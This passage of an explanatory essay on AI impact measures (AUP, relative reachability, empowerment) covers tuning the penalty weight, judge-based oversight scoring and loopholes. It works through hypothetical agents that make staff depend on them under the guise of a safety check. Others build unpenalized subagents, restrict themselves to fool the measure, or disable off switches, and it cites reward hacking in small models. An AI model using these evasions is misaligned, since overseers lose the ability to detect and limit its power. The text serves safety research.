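A language model might supply the missing simulator by turning a description of a situation into a formal model of the people, possible actions and results. Designers could then calculate reachability, attainable utility or empowerment exactly within that model. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues, 2026) tests how faithful such models are.

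Researchers asked five language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to formalize nine simple games, three times each. Of the 135 formalizations, 134 ran correctly and were internally consistent, but only 28 matched the structure of a reference version the researchers had written. They also computed a score that combines how much of the reference a formalization reproduces with how much of the formalization the reference supports. The average score was 0.366, where 1 is a perfect match.

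In the games, the usual mistake was to add things. For one bidding game with two possible bids, Claude Opus 5 wrote a version with four bids and 101 states, although the instructions ruled out invented bids. This would affect a power measure, because going from two bids to four raises a player's maximum empowerment over one step from 1 bit to 2 bits.

In 11 open-ended situations, such as dividing scarce resources, the language models usually made the opposite mistake and left features out. Four of the five included only 21% to 38% of the features the researchers expected. Omissions would be worse for detecting influence. If a model of the data job leaves out the staff, a rule that staff must ask permission has no effect in that model, so the penalty for Option C is zero however carefully the designers calculate it.

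The results also varied between attempts. With the same instructions and randomness set to its minimum, a language model matched the reference all three times in only 4 of 45 cases. In scenarios about local customs, naming the country changed the structure. Llama 3.3 wrote a model with 8 states for a workplace dispute set in India and one with 16 states for the same dispute set in the United States. Llama 3.3 made only one attempt at each version, so chance may explain part of this difference.

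Djaffal and colleagues did not calculate empowerment or reachability on the generated models, so the size of the resulting errors is unknown. A reasonable model can also differ from the reference, for example by describing the same game in more detail. AUP might be less affected by some mistakes than the other measures are, because it compares two actions within the same model and an error that affects both equally cancels out, though this doesn't correct for a person or consequence missing from the model.

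### Replacing attainable utility with scores from other models

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, avoid the simulator and the auxiliary policies altogether. Their method, Calibrated Collective Oversight, keeps the form of the AUP penalty but replaces each attainable utility with a score from another model. If qᵢ(s, a) is the score that judge *i* gives action *a* in state *s*, and a₀ is a cautious baseline action, the penalty is

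Δ(s, a) = Σᵢ |qᵢ(s, a) − qᵢ(s, a₀)|

The agent proposes several actions and rates how useful each would be, U(s, a). The method then picks the action with the highest U(s, a) − λΔ(s, a). This happens while the agent is working, so it requires no further training. With five judges and five possible actions, each step takes 25 scores, which language models can easily supply.

The method also sets λ automatically. After each step, the designers observe a loss ℓ, which is 1 if something bad happened and 0 if not, and update the weight:

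λ_new = λ_old + η(ℓ − α)

Here α is the tolerated rate of bad outcomes, and η sets how quickly λ changes. With α = 0.10 and η = 0.1, a violation raises λ by 0.09 and a clean step lowers it by 0.01. These changes cancel out when there is one violation for every nine clean steps, a rate of 10%.

Overman and Bayati turn this into a guarantee. Suppose that the baseline action never causes a loss and that the judges always give every other action a different set of scores. Then there is some weight λ̄ above which the agent always picks the baseline. Losses stop at that point, so λ can't rise more than one update beyond it. Adding up the updates over n steps from a starting weight λ₀ gives

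Average loss ≤ α + [(λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1] / n

If λ̄ is 1, λ₀ is 0 and η is 0.1, the extra term is 0.11 after 100 steps and 0.011 after 1,000. The guarantee holds for any sequence of situations, even one chosen by an adversary, but it takes many steps to become useful. It also doesn't suit rare disasters, because the weight rises only after a loss has occurred.

Adjusting the penalty weight λ can help even when the penalty uses real attainable utilities. Overman and Bayati compared an adaptive weight with a fixed one in a gridworld where the number of animals to avoid rose and fell with the seasons. The agents harmed animals about equally often, on 22.9% and 22.5% of steps, but the adaptive agent earned a reward of 70, compared with 62 for the other. The fixed weight made the agent wait needlessly in winter, when there were few animals around.

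The main text experiment used MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games that involve moral choices. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the available actions. Five copies of the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 scored them for avoiding harm, honesty, respect for autonomy, fairness and trust. Other calls to Sonnet counted ethical violations, and the baseline was the action with the fewest. The researchers ran each setting ten times for 100 steps in two games:

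| Setting | Violations, *Hero of Kendrickstone* | Reward | Violations, *Pendragon Rising* | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | 30.0% | 435.0 |
| Target of 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 12.0% | 343.3 |
| Target of 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 8.2% | 332.2 |
| Target of 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 6.1% | 316.2 |
| Always the baseline | 0% | 35.0 | 0% | 250.0 |

Violation rates stayed close to or below their targets. The loosest target did not reduce reward in the first game, but reduced it by about a fifth in the second. In a separate test on software repairs, the method solved 13.0% to 19.7% of tasks, depending on the target, compared with 29.0% without the penalty and 12.0% when it always chose the baseline.

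The close match between targets and results is less impressive than it looks, because the same kind of model call counted violations for the final results, chose the baseline, and determined when to raise λ. The experiment confirms that the feedback loop works, but gives little evidence of whether the five judges could notice a problem that the violation counter had missed.

The method solves the computational problem by changing what the penalty measures. An attainable utility is a prediction of what the agent could achieve after an action. The judges in MACHIAVELLI instead assessed how ethical an action was, and those in the software test looked for suspicious code. The 13 types of violation included killing, deception, stealing and spying, but not gaining power. Every judge could give a good rating to an agent that made itself indispensable openly and politely.

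The data job can illustrate this with invented scores from 0 to 1. Suppose the plain repair in Option A is the baseline, and the agent presents the permission rule in Option C as a safety check:

| Option | Honesty | Avoiding harm | Respect for autonomy | Penalty | Task reward | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: repairs and stops | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |
| C: staff must ask the agent | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
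| D: writes a guide for staff | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0.8 |

The agent picks C. The autonomy judge flags the rule, but only as a minor issue. D gets the largest penalty because all three judges score it above the baseline, and the absolute value makes a rise count as much as a fall. Counting rises makes sense in AUP because a rise in attainable utility may be a gain in power, but a rise in an ethics score is just an improvement. Designers could fix this by counting only falls, but the agent would still pick C.

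The automatic weight, λ, doesn't help here either. If nobody counts the permission rule as a violation, every step under it is treated as clean and λ keeps falling. Designers need to stop λ at zero, because the formula lets it become negative, which would reward the agent for actions that the judges score differently from the baseline.

Since the method accepts any score, designers could ask the judges about ability instead of ethics. A judge could estimate, from 0 to 1, how well the agent would be able to change the nightly report after each repair, whether or not it intended to. The penalty would then approximate AUP again, with a language model's guesses in place of trained policies. If the guesses were all too high by the same factor, this would do little harm, because designers could adjust λ to compensate. But the judge would have to rank the options correctly, and it could do that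 for Option C only if it predicted what the permission rule would let the agent do later. Overman and Bayati did not test judges of this kind.

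## When the penalty falls on useful work

Even a perfectly accurate power measure can lead designers to penalize an agent for doing its job well. Useful work usually requires access to something. In the test shop, for example, the agent had to log in to do its task. Useful work also usually changes something, and an agent that does it well often gets more responsibility.

Doing good work can raise the penalty too. In the data job, Option A leaves the agent's attainable utility for being consulted at 0.50. If staff liked the repair so much that they consulted the agent more, this figure might rise to 0.60. A's AUP penalty would then double from 0.10 to 0.20, and a clumsier repair would have the lower penalty.

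This overlap comes from the same property that lets AUP catch unlisted influence. A credential helps the agent with many goals, and it helps just as much if the agent is authorized to have it.

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with two tasks. In one, an agent has to cross a room with a vase in the shortest path. In the other, it has to make an omelette, which requires breaking eggs. A strict rule against irreversible changes would protect the vase but forbid the omelette, however much people wanted it. A penalty is more flexible because a large enough task reward can outweigh it.

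Suppose breaking the vase saves the first agent time worth 1 point, the omelette is worth 50, and each kind of breakage has a penalty of 0.5 before weighting. Then any λ between 2 and 100 protects the vase and allows the omelette. The penalty is the same for eggs and vases, so λ separates them only because breaking the eggs earns so much more reward. Influence is harder to separate this way, because an agent with more influence can often do its task better, as in Option C.

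Some useful changes earn no task reward. Lindner and colleagues imagine that the AI system running a chemical plant finds a free way to capture carbon dioxide. People would presumably want the system to capture it, but a penalty on any change would discourage the system from doing so.

### How λ changes the agent's choice

The attainable utilities invented for the data job give these totals:

| Option | Penalty on any change | Penalty on gains only |
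|---|---|---|
| A: repairs and stops | 1 − 0.10λ | 1 − 0.10λ |
| B: keeps a credential | 1 − 1.10λ | 1 − 1.10λ |
| C: staff must ask the agent | 1.5 − 0.90λ | 1.5 − 0.90λ |
| D: writes a guide for staff | 1.2 − 0.40λ | 1.2 − 0.10λ |

If the penalty covers any change, D beats C when 1.2 − 0.40λ is more than 1.5 − 0.90λ, which means λ must be above 0.60. D beats A when its extra reward of 0.20 exceeds its extra penalty of 0.30λ, which means λ must be below 0.667. If the penalty covers only gains, D beats C when 0.80λ exceeds 0.30, or λ is above 0.375, and it always beats A because the two have the same penalty. Doing nothing scores zero, so the agent stops working once every other total is negative.

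| λ | Choice if any change counts | Choice if only gains count |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.375 | C | C |
| 0.375 to 0.60 | C | D |
| 0.60 to 0.667 | D | D |
| 0.667 to 10 | A | D |
| 10 to 12 | Nothing | D |
| Above 12 | Nothing | Nothing |

When the penalty counts any change, only values in the narrow range from 0.60 to 0.667 prevent displacement and still get the company its guide. Most higher values are also safe, but the agent then does only the bare repair. This fits the warning by Krakovna and colleagues that penalizing any change can hinder welcome improvements.

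The band is narrow because extra help and unwanted influence add almost the same reward per unit of penalty. Moving from A to D adds 0.20 reward and 0.30 penalty, a ratio of 0.667. Moving from D to C adds 0.30 reward and 0.50 penalty, a ratio of 0.60. If C's reward were 1.54 instead of 1.50, the second ratio would be 0.68, and the agent would not write the guide at any value of λ. Designers will rarely know the rewards to within 0.04.

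The right λ also depends on the size of the rewards. For a job with the same penalties but twice the rewards, the agent picks D only when λ is between 1.20 and 1.33. If designers had set λ to 0.65 based on the first job, the agent would choose C in the second.

A limit on the penalty would avoid this problem. If designers told the agent to earn as much as possible with a penalty of at most 0.5, it would choose D in both jobs, and any limit from 0.40 to just under 0.90 would have the same effect. Lindner and colleagues note that λ can be seen as a stand-in for such a limit. But a fixed limit is as rigid as the rule that forbade the omelette. An agent could not do a task that required a login with a penalty of 0.95, however valuable the work, while an agent below the limit could gain power for almost no benefit.

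### Lowering λ until the agent becomes useful

Turner has proposed starting with a λ large enough that the agent does nothing, then lowering it slowly until the agent does something useful. If catastrophic plans require much more power than useful ones, the agent should adopt a useful plan before λ is low enough to allow a catastrophic one.

Suppose task rewards lie between 0 and 1, an acceptable plan earns 0.5 and has a penalty of 1, and every catastrophic plan has a penalty of at least 10. The acceptable plan scores 0.5 − λ, so it beats doing nothing once λ falls below 0.5. A catastrophic plan scores at most 1 − 10λ, so it can't beat the acceptable plan unless λ is below 0.5/9, or about 0.056. Designers could therefore lower λ from 0.5 to about 0.056, a factor of nine, before a catastrophic plan could win.

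Designers can get this guarantee without knowing every plan, but they need an upper limit on the penalty of some acceptable plan, a lower limit on the penalties of all catastrophic plans, and a high enough starting value of λ. Someone also has to recognize when the agent's behavior is good enough to stop.

The margin may be narrower for everyday influence. C's penalty is only 2.25 times D's. If designers start λ at 8 and keep halving it, they get the bare repair at 1 and staff dependence at 0.5. To be sure of reaching a λ at which the agent writes the guide, they would have to reduce it by no more than 10% at a time. Lindner and colleagues warn that tuning in fixed steps can jump from a λ at which the agent does nothing to one at which it behaves unsafely. They add that Armstrong and Levinstein had already found that the useful range can be very small and hard to find safely.

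The problem gets worse when small actions have large, unpredictable effects. In an office, the time an agent reports a repair may change who reads the message and what they do that afternoon. Suppose such effects add 2 to the penalty for every repair in the data job, and the penalty counts any change, whether gain or loss. Then the agent does nothing when λ is above 0.517 and picks C when it is lower. It doesn't pick the bare repair or the guide at any value of λ. If the penalty counts only gains, with the same 2 added, the agent still picks D when λ is between 0.375 and 0.571.

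Lindner and colleagues expect this pressure toward inaction to grow as agents get better at predicting the detailed consequences of their actions. Designers could make the agent worse at prediction, but it needs that ability to avoid harmful side effects.

Tuning λ also can't help if the measure ranks the options wrongly. In the chemical plant example, the penalty depends on the total mass of waste, so a high λ shuts the plant down and a lower one risks releasing toxic waste.

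Designers may not discover that λ is too low until staff depend on the agent. Lindner and colleagues recommend testing in environments that increasingly resemble the real one, but a test copy of a company's software doesn't include the staff. Overman and Bayati's method adjusts λ automatically, but only after a violation, and the agent in their software test solved fewer tasks with this adjustment.

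### Deriving λ from the chance of correction

Theory might replace some of this trial and error. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, model an agent that works on an imperfect goal until people tell it the true one. At each step, there is a fixed probability p that they do so. Until then, the agent should earn what it can and stay able to pursue whatever goal they might reveal. The paper proves that its best policy maximizes the discounted total of

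R̄(s) − [p/(1 − p)] × E[V*_R(s_∅) − V*_R(s)]

Here R̄(s) is the average reward for the agent's current state s over all the goals that might be the true one. V*_R(s) is the agent's attainable utility from s if the true goal is R, and s_∅ is a baseline state, such as the inaction baseline. E averages over the possible goals and any chance events in the baseline.

The fraction p/(1 − p) corresponds to λ. It equals 0.01 if people correct the agent once in 101 steps on average, and 1 if there is an even chance of correction at every step. Designers could therefore choose λ by estimating how soon they would probably correct the agent. They would also need to know which goals they might reveal and how likely each one was, which the paper concedes is hard to specify.

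This formula supports penalizing lost options, but it is unsuitable for limiting power because it also rewards the agent for gaining power. It has no absolute value, so when the agent becomes more able to achieve the possible goals, the term in square brackets after E is negative and the agent's reward goes up. Suppose the three auxiliary goals in the data job were equally likely to be the true goal and p were 0.5. The formula would add 0.30 to C's reward and subtract about 0.07 from D's.

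Turner and colleagues acknowledge that an agent seeking power might prevent people from correcting it. Their model leaves out this danger because the correction arrives at a random time that the agent can't influence.

The researchers also tested whether AUP keeps an agent able to switch goals. They used two levels from the 2019 gridworld study and, after ten steps, replaced the agent's goal with one of 1,000 randomly generated goals. In the level with the crate, the AUP agent scored higher than an agent without a penalty for 78% of the goals. In the level with a person pacing back and forth, it scored higher for only 49%, and the researchers couldn't explain the difference.

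In a further test, they removed the absolute value from the AUP penalty itself, so that gains in ability reduced the agent's reward and losses increased it. The agent behaved the same way as under ordinary AUP in both levels. In the data job, the two penalties would lead to different choices. With the modified penalty, D would score 1.2 + 0.20λ, and the agent would write the guide for any λ above about 0.27. But it would also earn a bonus of 0.20λ for deleting the customer table.

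### Comparing with the least power a task needs

Designers could instead penalize only the power an agent gains beyond what its task requires. From each action's penalty, they would subtract the penalty of the least powerful way to do the task, counting any negative result as zero. In the test shop, every way to do the task involved logging in, so the login would add nothing to the penalty. In the unpredictable office, the 2 points added to every repair would cancel out.

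The least powerful repair in the data job is A, with a penalty of 0.10. The subtraction reduces this to zero, so the agent no longer has a reason to leave the job broken at a high λ. But the differences between the repairs' penalties stay the same. If any change counts, the agent still writes the guide only when λ is between 0.60 and 0.667. If only gains count, it writes the guide at any λ above 0.375, because D's penalty is also zero.

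This method requires designers to know the least powerful way to do each task. Companies make a similar judgment when they give employees only the permissions their jobs require. But permissions are easy to list, and it would be harder to say how much a good repair should increase the staff's reliance on the agent.

The result also depends on how precisely the company describes the task. If it asks for a repair that staff can maintain themselves, A no longer qualifies, so D becomes the least powerful way to do the task and has a penalty of zero. C's penalty becomes 0.50, and the agent writes the guide at any λ above 0.60, even if any change counts. Adding this requirement is more effective than fine-tuning λ, but the company has to know that it wants the guide.

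### Weighting goals by what people value

Designers can make the measure reflect that people care more about some changes than others. Krakovna and colleagues suggest giving each state its own weight in relative reachability and learning the weights from human feedback. Designers could do the same with the auxiliary goals in AUP. If the company doesn't mind the agent losing its role as a consultant, designers could give that goal a weight of zero in both the penalty and the scaling term. If the penalty counts any change, the agent then writes the guide when λ is between 0.375 and 6, a far wider range than before.

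But being consulted is also the goal that most directly reflects how much staff depend on the agent. If its weight is zero, the agent is not penalized for losing that role or for expanding it. Feedback from staff might lead to the same mistake, because people who find the agent convenient may see nothing wrong with relying on it.

An agent can learn some of what people value without asking them. In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, an online discussion that Turner started, Krakovna mentions a method called RLSP, which infers what people care about from the state of the world when the agent arrives. For example, an intact vase in a busy room suggests that people have avoided breaking it. Similarly, existing file permissions may show whom a company trusts with its payroll, but they show less about how much staff should rely on a new agent.

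Lindner and colleagues suggest that a high penalty could prompt the agent to ask its designers for feedback, instead of reducing its reward. If the data-job agent had to ask before any action with a penalty above 0.3, it would ask about B, C and D, and the company could approve the guide. Designers would then judge a few plans instead of setting weights for every goal. The reviews would take staff time, and reviewers would still have to recognize that a permission rule presented as a safety check gives the agent power.

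### Can a measure do without human values?

All of these remedies require some information about what people want, and researchers disagree about whether a good measure could do without it. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2019 that it is hard for a measure to be at once objective (independent of human values), safe (preventing every catastrophe) and useful (still letting the AI do worthwhile things). An enormous penalty on everything except doing nothing would be objective and safe, but it would make the agent useless. Shah expected a strong tradeoff between usefulness and the other two, and thought work on impact measures had not yet dealt with it.

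In *best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast AXRP, argued that any computer doing important work changes the weather and who meets whom, at least slightly. To exclude such changes, a measure would need to describe the world in much the same terms people use to judge it. Providing that description might take as much human input as teaching an AI human values directly, in which case the measure would be unnecessary. Filan called this "more of an impression than a belief".

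Another participant, Wei Dai, objected that AUP seemed to aim only at preventing catastrophes, and that an AI safe only in that sense could still do too much smaller harm to be used for ordinary work, such as inventing a better widget. This objection matters for an agent working in a company, where unwanted influence will usually be far from catastrophic.

Turner responded to such doubts by arguing that limiting how much power an agent gains requires no information about human values, because the same kinds of power help with very different goals. He also suggested that an impact measure might stop a powerful agent with an imperfect goal from ruining things "without assuming anything about the objective". Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, quotes this claim skeptically in *Impact measurement and value-neutrality verification*.

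Krakovna partly agrees with Shah. In a 2021 interview on AXRP, she said that a measure probably can't be both independent of human values and useful. Filan had asked how to distinguish an AI that deliberately steers a hurricane into a city from one that changes the weather by accident, other than by caring more about one than the other. But in the earlier discussion, Krakovna had argued that independence from human values isn't very important in itself. She argued that a measure only needs to be easier to specify than human values in general, and that a varied set of goals people care about might meet that standard.

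The data job supports Turner's view on detecting power and Shah's on usefulness. AUP penalizes C more than D without any information about whether the company wants staff to depend on the agent. But recognizing that the guide is worth having, or that a login is legitimate, requires knowing what the company wants. A clear task description and a few well-chosen goals would provide much of that information and are far easier to write than a full account of human values, so Krakovna's standard seems the most practical of the three.

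Krakovna was most concerned that randomly chosen goals would mostly reward particular arrangements of air molecules. She noted that an agent that can't perceive such details will ignore them, as people do. An agent that works in text and software already can't perceive them. But she pointed out that some things people care about are also hard to perceive, such as poisonous gas in a room. A software agent, for example, might not perceive a meeting where staff agree to send it every change for approval.

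## Loopholes in the general measures

A general measure would miss some influence even if the agent had a perfect model of the world. AUP depends on how well the agent itself could pursue each auxiliary goal, and relative reachability depends on which states the agent itself could reach. Both measures count what other systems can do only if the agent can make use of it. An agent may therefore be able to build a *subagent*, a separate system that acts by itself and can become powerful without changing the agent's own score.

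### A world with two buttons

Armstrong (2020), in *Subagents and Impact Measures, Full and Fully Illustrated*, works through this problem in a gridworld. The agent earns a reward of 1 when any robot first steps on a blue button. The penalty has a single auxiliary goal, which gives a reward of 1 when any robot first steps on a red button. An agent d moves from the red button has an attainable utility of γ^d for this goal. The agent starts eight moves away, so with γ = 0.9 its attainable utility is 0.43.

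An agent can reach the blue button in nine moves through a short corridor that runs right past the red button, or in 28 moves through a winding corridor that avoids it. Suppose the penalty counts only gains and uses the inaction baseline. If the agent had done nothing, it would still be eight moves from the red button, so its baseline attainable utility stays at 0.43. In the short corridor, its attainable utility would rise to 0.9. If λ is large, the agent takes the winding corridor, and its discounted reward is only 0.9²⁸, or about 0.05.

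However, the agent can assemble a second robot from three parts next to it. If this takes five turns, the second robot can walk down the short corridor and reach the blue button on turn 14, for a reward of 0.23. Building the robot beats the long walk if it takes fewer than 19 turns. The agent itself stays eight moves from the red button throughout, so its attainable utility is still 0.43 even when the second robot is right beside that button, and the penalty is zero.

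The trick works only if the agent gives up control of the subagent. If the subagent would obey a shout of "go south", the agent could get the red button pressed in one turn, and its attainable utility would be 0.9. Armstrong's agent therefore fixes the subagent's program early and makes it hard to change. Under this program, the subagent does nothing while the agent is heading for the red button, and otherwise acts freely within certain limits.

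The main limit is that the subagent can't press the red button. As the subagent approached the button, the agent's best plan for the auxiliary goal would be to wait for the subagent to press it, and the agent's attainable utility would rise toward 1. So the penalty discourages the subagent from pressing the button, but not from gaining the ability to press it. This defeats the purpose of a power measure, which is meant to detect an ability before anyone uses it.

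The stepwise baseline allows even more, because it never penalizes a no-op. Once the subagent is running, the agent can stand still forever while the subagent does anything, including pressing the red button. Only building the subagent could incur a penalty, and the subagent is programmed to prevent that. If the agent set off for the red button, the subagent would help or hinder it just enough to leave the agent's attainable utility unchanged. Inaction rollouts bring back the limits of the inaction baseline, because they include what the subagent does while the agent stands still.

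Another of Armstrong's posts, *Appendix: how a subagent could get powerful* (2020), makes the gain in power easier to see. A robot walks along a corridor lined with squares that permanently give it the ability to teleport. The penalty's auxiliary goal is to stand on a button that only a teleporting robot can reach. With a high λ, the robot zigzags down the corridor, staying two moves from the nearest such square, and never learns to teleport. But if it can build a subagent quickly enough, it does better by standing still while the subagent learns to teleport and jumps straight to the goal. In a comment on the post, Turner wrote that the agent can make the formal measure stop tracking its actual powers, and called this the main open problem in impact measurement.

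Designers could add the subagent's abilities to the agent's score, but Armstrong objects that they would first have to define a subagent. The agent could get the same result by starting a boulder rolling along the right path, and it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could achieve if it pursued another goal. On a company's servers, a scheduled script that has no goals and makes no decisions might serve the same purpose as the boulder.

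The data job shows what this loophole could look like at work. Suppose that in a new Option E, the agent repairs the job and starts a second agent, which from then on approves or rejects every change that staff request. The second agent takes no orders, but it lets the first agent do exactly what it could have done after the plain repair in Option A. If E earns the same task reward as Option C, the AUP scores with all three auxiliary goals are:

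| Option | Penalty | Task reward | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: repairs and stops | 0.10 | 1 | 0.90 |
| C: staff must ask the agent | 0.90 | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| D: writes a guide for staff | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.80 |
| E: staff must ask a second agent | 0.10 | 1.5 | 1.40 |

Staff are as dependent as they were under C, but the penalty is the same as for A. Raising λ doesn't help, because E has the highest total at every value below 15, and above that the agent does nothing.

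Maximal empowerment should have the same gap, because it measures how much the agent's future actions could affect later states, and the second agent's behavior no longer depends on those actions.

### Why gains are harder to penalize than losses

Armstrong's results depend on the baseline and on whether the penalty counts gains or losses. He also considers measures that track facts about the world without asking what the agent could do. An example is an earlier proposal of his to check billions of details, which, as Naiff and Goel (2023) note in *Low-impact agency*, might include the air pressure in Dhaka or the closing price of the Shanghai stock exchange. This table summarizes his conclusions:

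| What the penalty is based on | Stepwise baseline | Inaction baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | Subagent defeats it | Penalty holds |
| Losses in the agent's abilities | Subagent defeats it | Penalty holds |
| Gains in the agent's abilities | Subagent defeats it | Subagent mostly defeats it |

Armstrong explains why a penalty on losses still works under the inaction baseline by changing the gridworld so that the subagent has no legs unless the agent gives up its own. The agent starts 15 moves from the red button, with an attainable utility of 0.21. If it gives its legs to an independent subagent, it can no longer get the button pressed, and the penalty is 0.21. It can avoid this loss by building an obedient subagent that it could order to press the button, but the measure then counts the subagent's abilities as the agent's own.

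A subagent can therefore help an agent become stronger than the penalty allows, but not weaker. If the penalty counts any change, the agent needs a subagent that it controls enough to lose nothing but not enough to gain anything. Armstrong thinks a capable agent could probably manage this, and points out that the penalty doesn't need to be zero, only lower than it would be if the agent did the work itself.

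He concludes that relative reachability holds under the inaction baseline. With AUP, an agent could probably build the subagent, which would mostly neutralize the penalty. The measures differ here because standard relative reachability counts only losses, while AUP also counts gains. Whether they use states or goals makes no difference. If relative reachability counted gains, it would have the same loophole.

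Creating a subagent does not get around the relative reachability penalty, because that penalty never applied to gains in power. This is not much of an advantage when the aim is to limit influence. Naiff and Goel add that a very powerful agent can make large changes and still keep its ability to reach other states, so an agent can get around the penalty by gaining power.

A penalty on losses may still make subagents safer. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, considers penalties that keep an agent able to switch to other goals. He expects that when resources are limited and the future is uncertain, such an agent will tend to build only subagents it can easily stop or redirect. This fits Armstrong's result, since a subagent outside the agent's control could use up resources the agent might need later. But the company may be unable to redirect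 a subagent that the agent can redirect.

### Lowering the score by restricting oneself

Building a subagent is one way for an agent to lower its score by limiting its own future actions. This works because the measures depend on what the agent could do in the future. In the two-button world, Armstrong's agent could make itself unable to turn while walking. It could then go straight down the short corridor without being able to step aside onto the red button, so its attainable utility would not rise.

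In the data job, Option B has an AUP penalty of 1.10 because the agent keeps an administrator credential. Suppose the agent also installs a filter that stops it from using the credential for any of the three auxiliary goals. Its attainable utilities then match those after the plain repair, so the penalty falls to 0.10. But if the credential also opens the payroll system, which none of the goals involve, the agent can still change people's pay.

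Designers will often want an agent to restrict itself. If the agent deleted the credential, the penalty would fall by the same amount and the agent would really have less power. The loophole exists because a restriction on the measured goals alone lowers the penalty as much as a restriction on everything. A more varied set of goals would make the filter harder to design, since it would have to block more uses of the credential. If it had to block them all, the credential would be worthless.

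A conditional restriction avoids that difficulty. In Armstrong's most extreme example, the original agent sits inside its subagent, which has promised to obey it in circumstances that will never arise. The measure is calculated as if the agent were pursuing the auxiliary goal, so it includes the effect of this promise. In practice, the agent never gives an order, and the subagent is the same agent with fewer restrictions.

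### Turner's repairs

Turner responded in February 2020 with a series of changes to the AUP formula. He began with a penalty whose only auxiliary goal was to stay switched on, which he considered a fairly good proxy for power. An agent could get around it with a machine that watched the agent's behavior. If the agent started to pursue survival for its own sake, the machine would limit the agent's chances of survival to what they had been before. The agent could then gain power for its real task without raising its measured ability to survive.

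Turner's first change was to use the agent's own task as the auxiliary goal. An agent normally seeks power to do better at its task, and becoming more able to do the task raises its attainable utility for that task. The watching machine becomes useless, because any limit it placed on the agent's measured ability would also limit the agent's real ability. The agent actually maximizes the task reward minus the penalty, but since the penalty only subtracts, the agent can never expect more from that total than from the task reward alone. A limit on the attainable task reward therefore limits the total too.

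With this change, the agent would incur a penalty just for making progress, because attainable utility includes the reward it gets immediately. To avoid this, Turner compared only the utilities attainable from the states that follow the action and the no-op. Evan Hubinger pointed out that this is safe only if it is safe for the agent to collect as much reward as it can in a single step, since those rewards no longer add to the penalty.

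Next, Turner changed the scaling. The original formula divides the penalty by the agent's attainable utility after a no-op, so the penalty shrinks as the agent becomes more powerful. He thought this was backwards, because an agent might raise its attainable utility from 0.5 to 0.9 by being more useful to its designers but would probably have to take power from people to raise it from 0.9 to 0.99. He divided instead by what the agent would lose by doing nothing for one step.

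Suppose the agent's attainable utility is 0.90 if it takes the best action and 0.89 if it takes a no-op, and that immediate rewards and discounting make no difference. Under the old scaling, the best action has a penalty of 0.01/0.89, or about 0.01, before weighting. Under the new scaling, its penalty is 0.01/0.01 = 1. A milder action with an attainable utility of 0.892 has a penalty of 0.2. The agent now gets a substantial penalty whenever it follows its best plan closely, even if no single step gains it much power.

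Finally, Turner stopped counting losses. They had mattered when the auxiliary goals stood for things that other people might care about, but an agent that becomes worse at its own task is no threat. With s′ for the state after the action, s″ for the state after a no-op, and V* and Q for attainable utility on the agent's own task, the finished penalty is

λ × max(E[V*(s′)] − E[V*(s″)], 0) / (V*(s) − Q(s, ∅))

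Turner tested the new formula on the off-switch level from the 2019 gridworld study. The agent disabled the switch only at values of λ up to 0.125, whereas the original model-free agent disabled it at values up to 1. The formula also doesn't require designers to pick auxiliary goals by hand, a considerable advantage when they can't list every goal that matters.

But the no-op is still in the formula, and Armstrong explained to Turner how an agent could exploit it. Suppose a subagent takes N turns to build. The agent programs the subagent so that if it is finished on time, it holds the agent back for one turn and then works on the task, but if it is finished a turn late, it starts work immediately. At every stage, continuing to build is then worth the same as pausing for a turn, so the building adds nothing to the penalty. Afterwards the agent takes only no-ops, and the formula compares each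 no-op with itself, which gives zero however well V* measures power.

Turner largely agreed that the underlying problem was the agent's ability to restrict its own future actions, and wondered whether some design could remove the incentive to do so. The problem had persisted through all the other changes, which he took as evidence that it was harder than the rest. But he considered this evidence weak, because critics had called earlier problems fatal to AUP and a better design choice had usually solved them.

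A more recent approach relies less on the power measure. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* ranks five objectives and puts its version of AUP fourth, after deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable and telling the truth, but before the task. One theorem covers agents that create further agents. It puts an upper limit on the probability of breaking any safety requirement, provided the agent learns the objectives accurately and plans nearly as well as possible.

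If subagents also had to obey shutdown commands, Option E would be much less worrying. But the low-impact requirement protects people only as well as the paper's penalty measures power. In the single-step version, a subagent would show up in the penalty when it changed something the auxiliary goals track, but not while it was only able to change it. The paper also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent will ever break the requirements after an attacker modifies it, although checks over a limited number of steps are feasible. Presumably an arbitrary subagent would be just as hard to check.

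### Would a trained model look for these loopholes?

Armstrong's argument assumes an agent that searches through possible plans for the one with the highest reward after the penalty. Turner came to doubt that trained systems work this way. In his 2021 interview on AXRP, he called maximizing an objective an unnatural way to think about the properties people want from a powerful AI. In 2022 he argued that a trained network does not, in general, pursue its reward. Training uses reward to adjust the network so that whatever led to the reward becomes more likely. If a person presses a reward button each time a robot puts trash away, the robot will probably learn to put trash away, but this process need not make it care about the button.

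On this view, the subagent argument poorly predicts what a trained agent will do. Training can reinforce a behavior only after the agent has tried it, and an agent is unlikely to stumble on a subagent that balances its maker's abilities exactly. But the objection also weakens the case for the penalty, because a trained model doesn't have to calculate a penalty before it acts. The penalty affects the model only through the behavior it discouraged during training, so the model isn't guaranteed to avoid forms of power that never came up in training.

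Experiments with small language models support the view that training often misses the best plan. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) puts models into text versions of safety gridworlds, where a hidden score tracks what the designers really want. Models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters settled on the first strategies that earned reward and never found the safe ones, even when prompts encouraged exploration. In a level about accepting interruption, a high hidden score reflected a misunderstanding of the level, so a model that leaves an off switch alone hasn't necessarily learned to accept being switched off.

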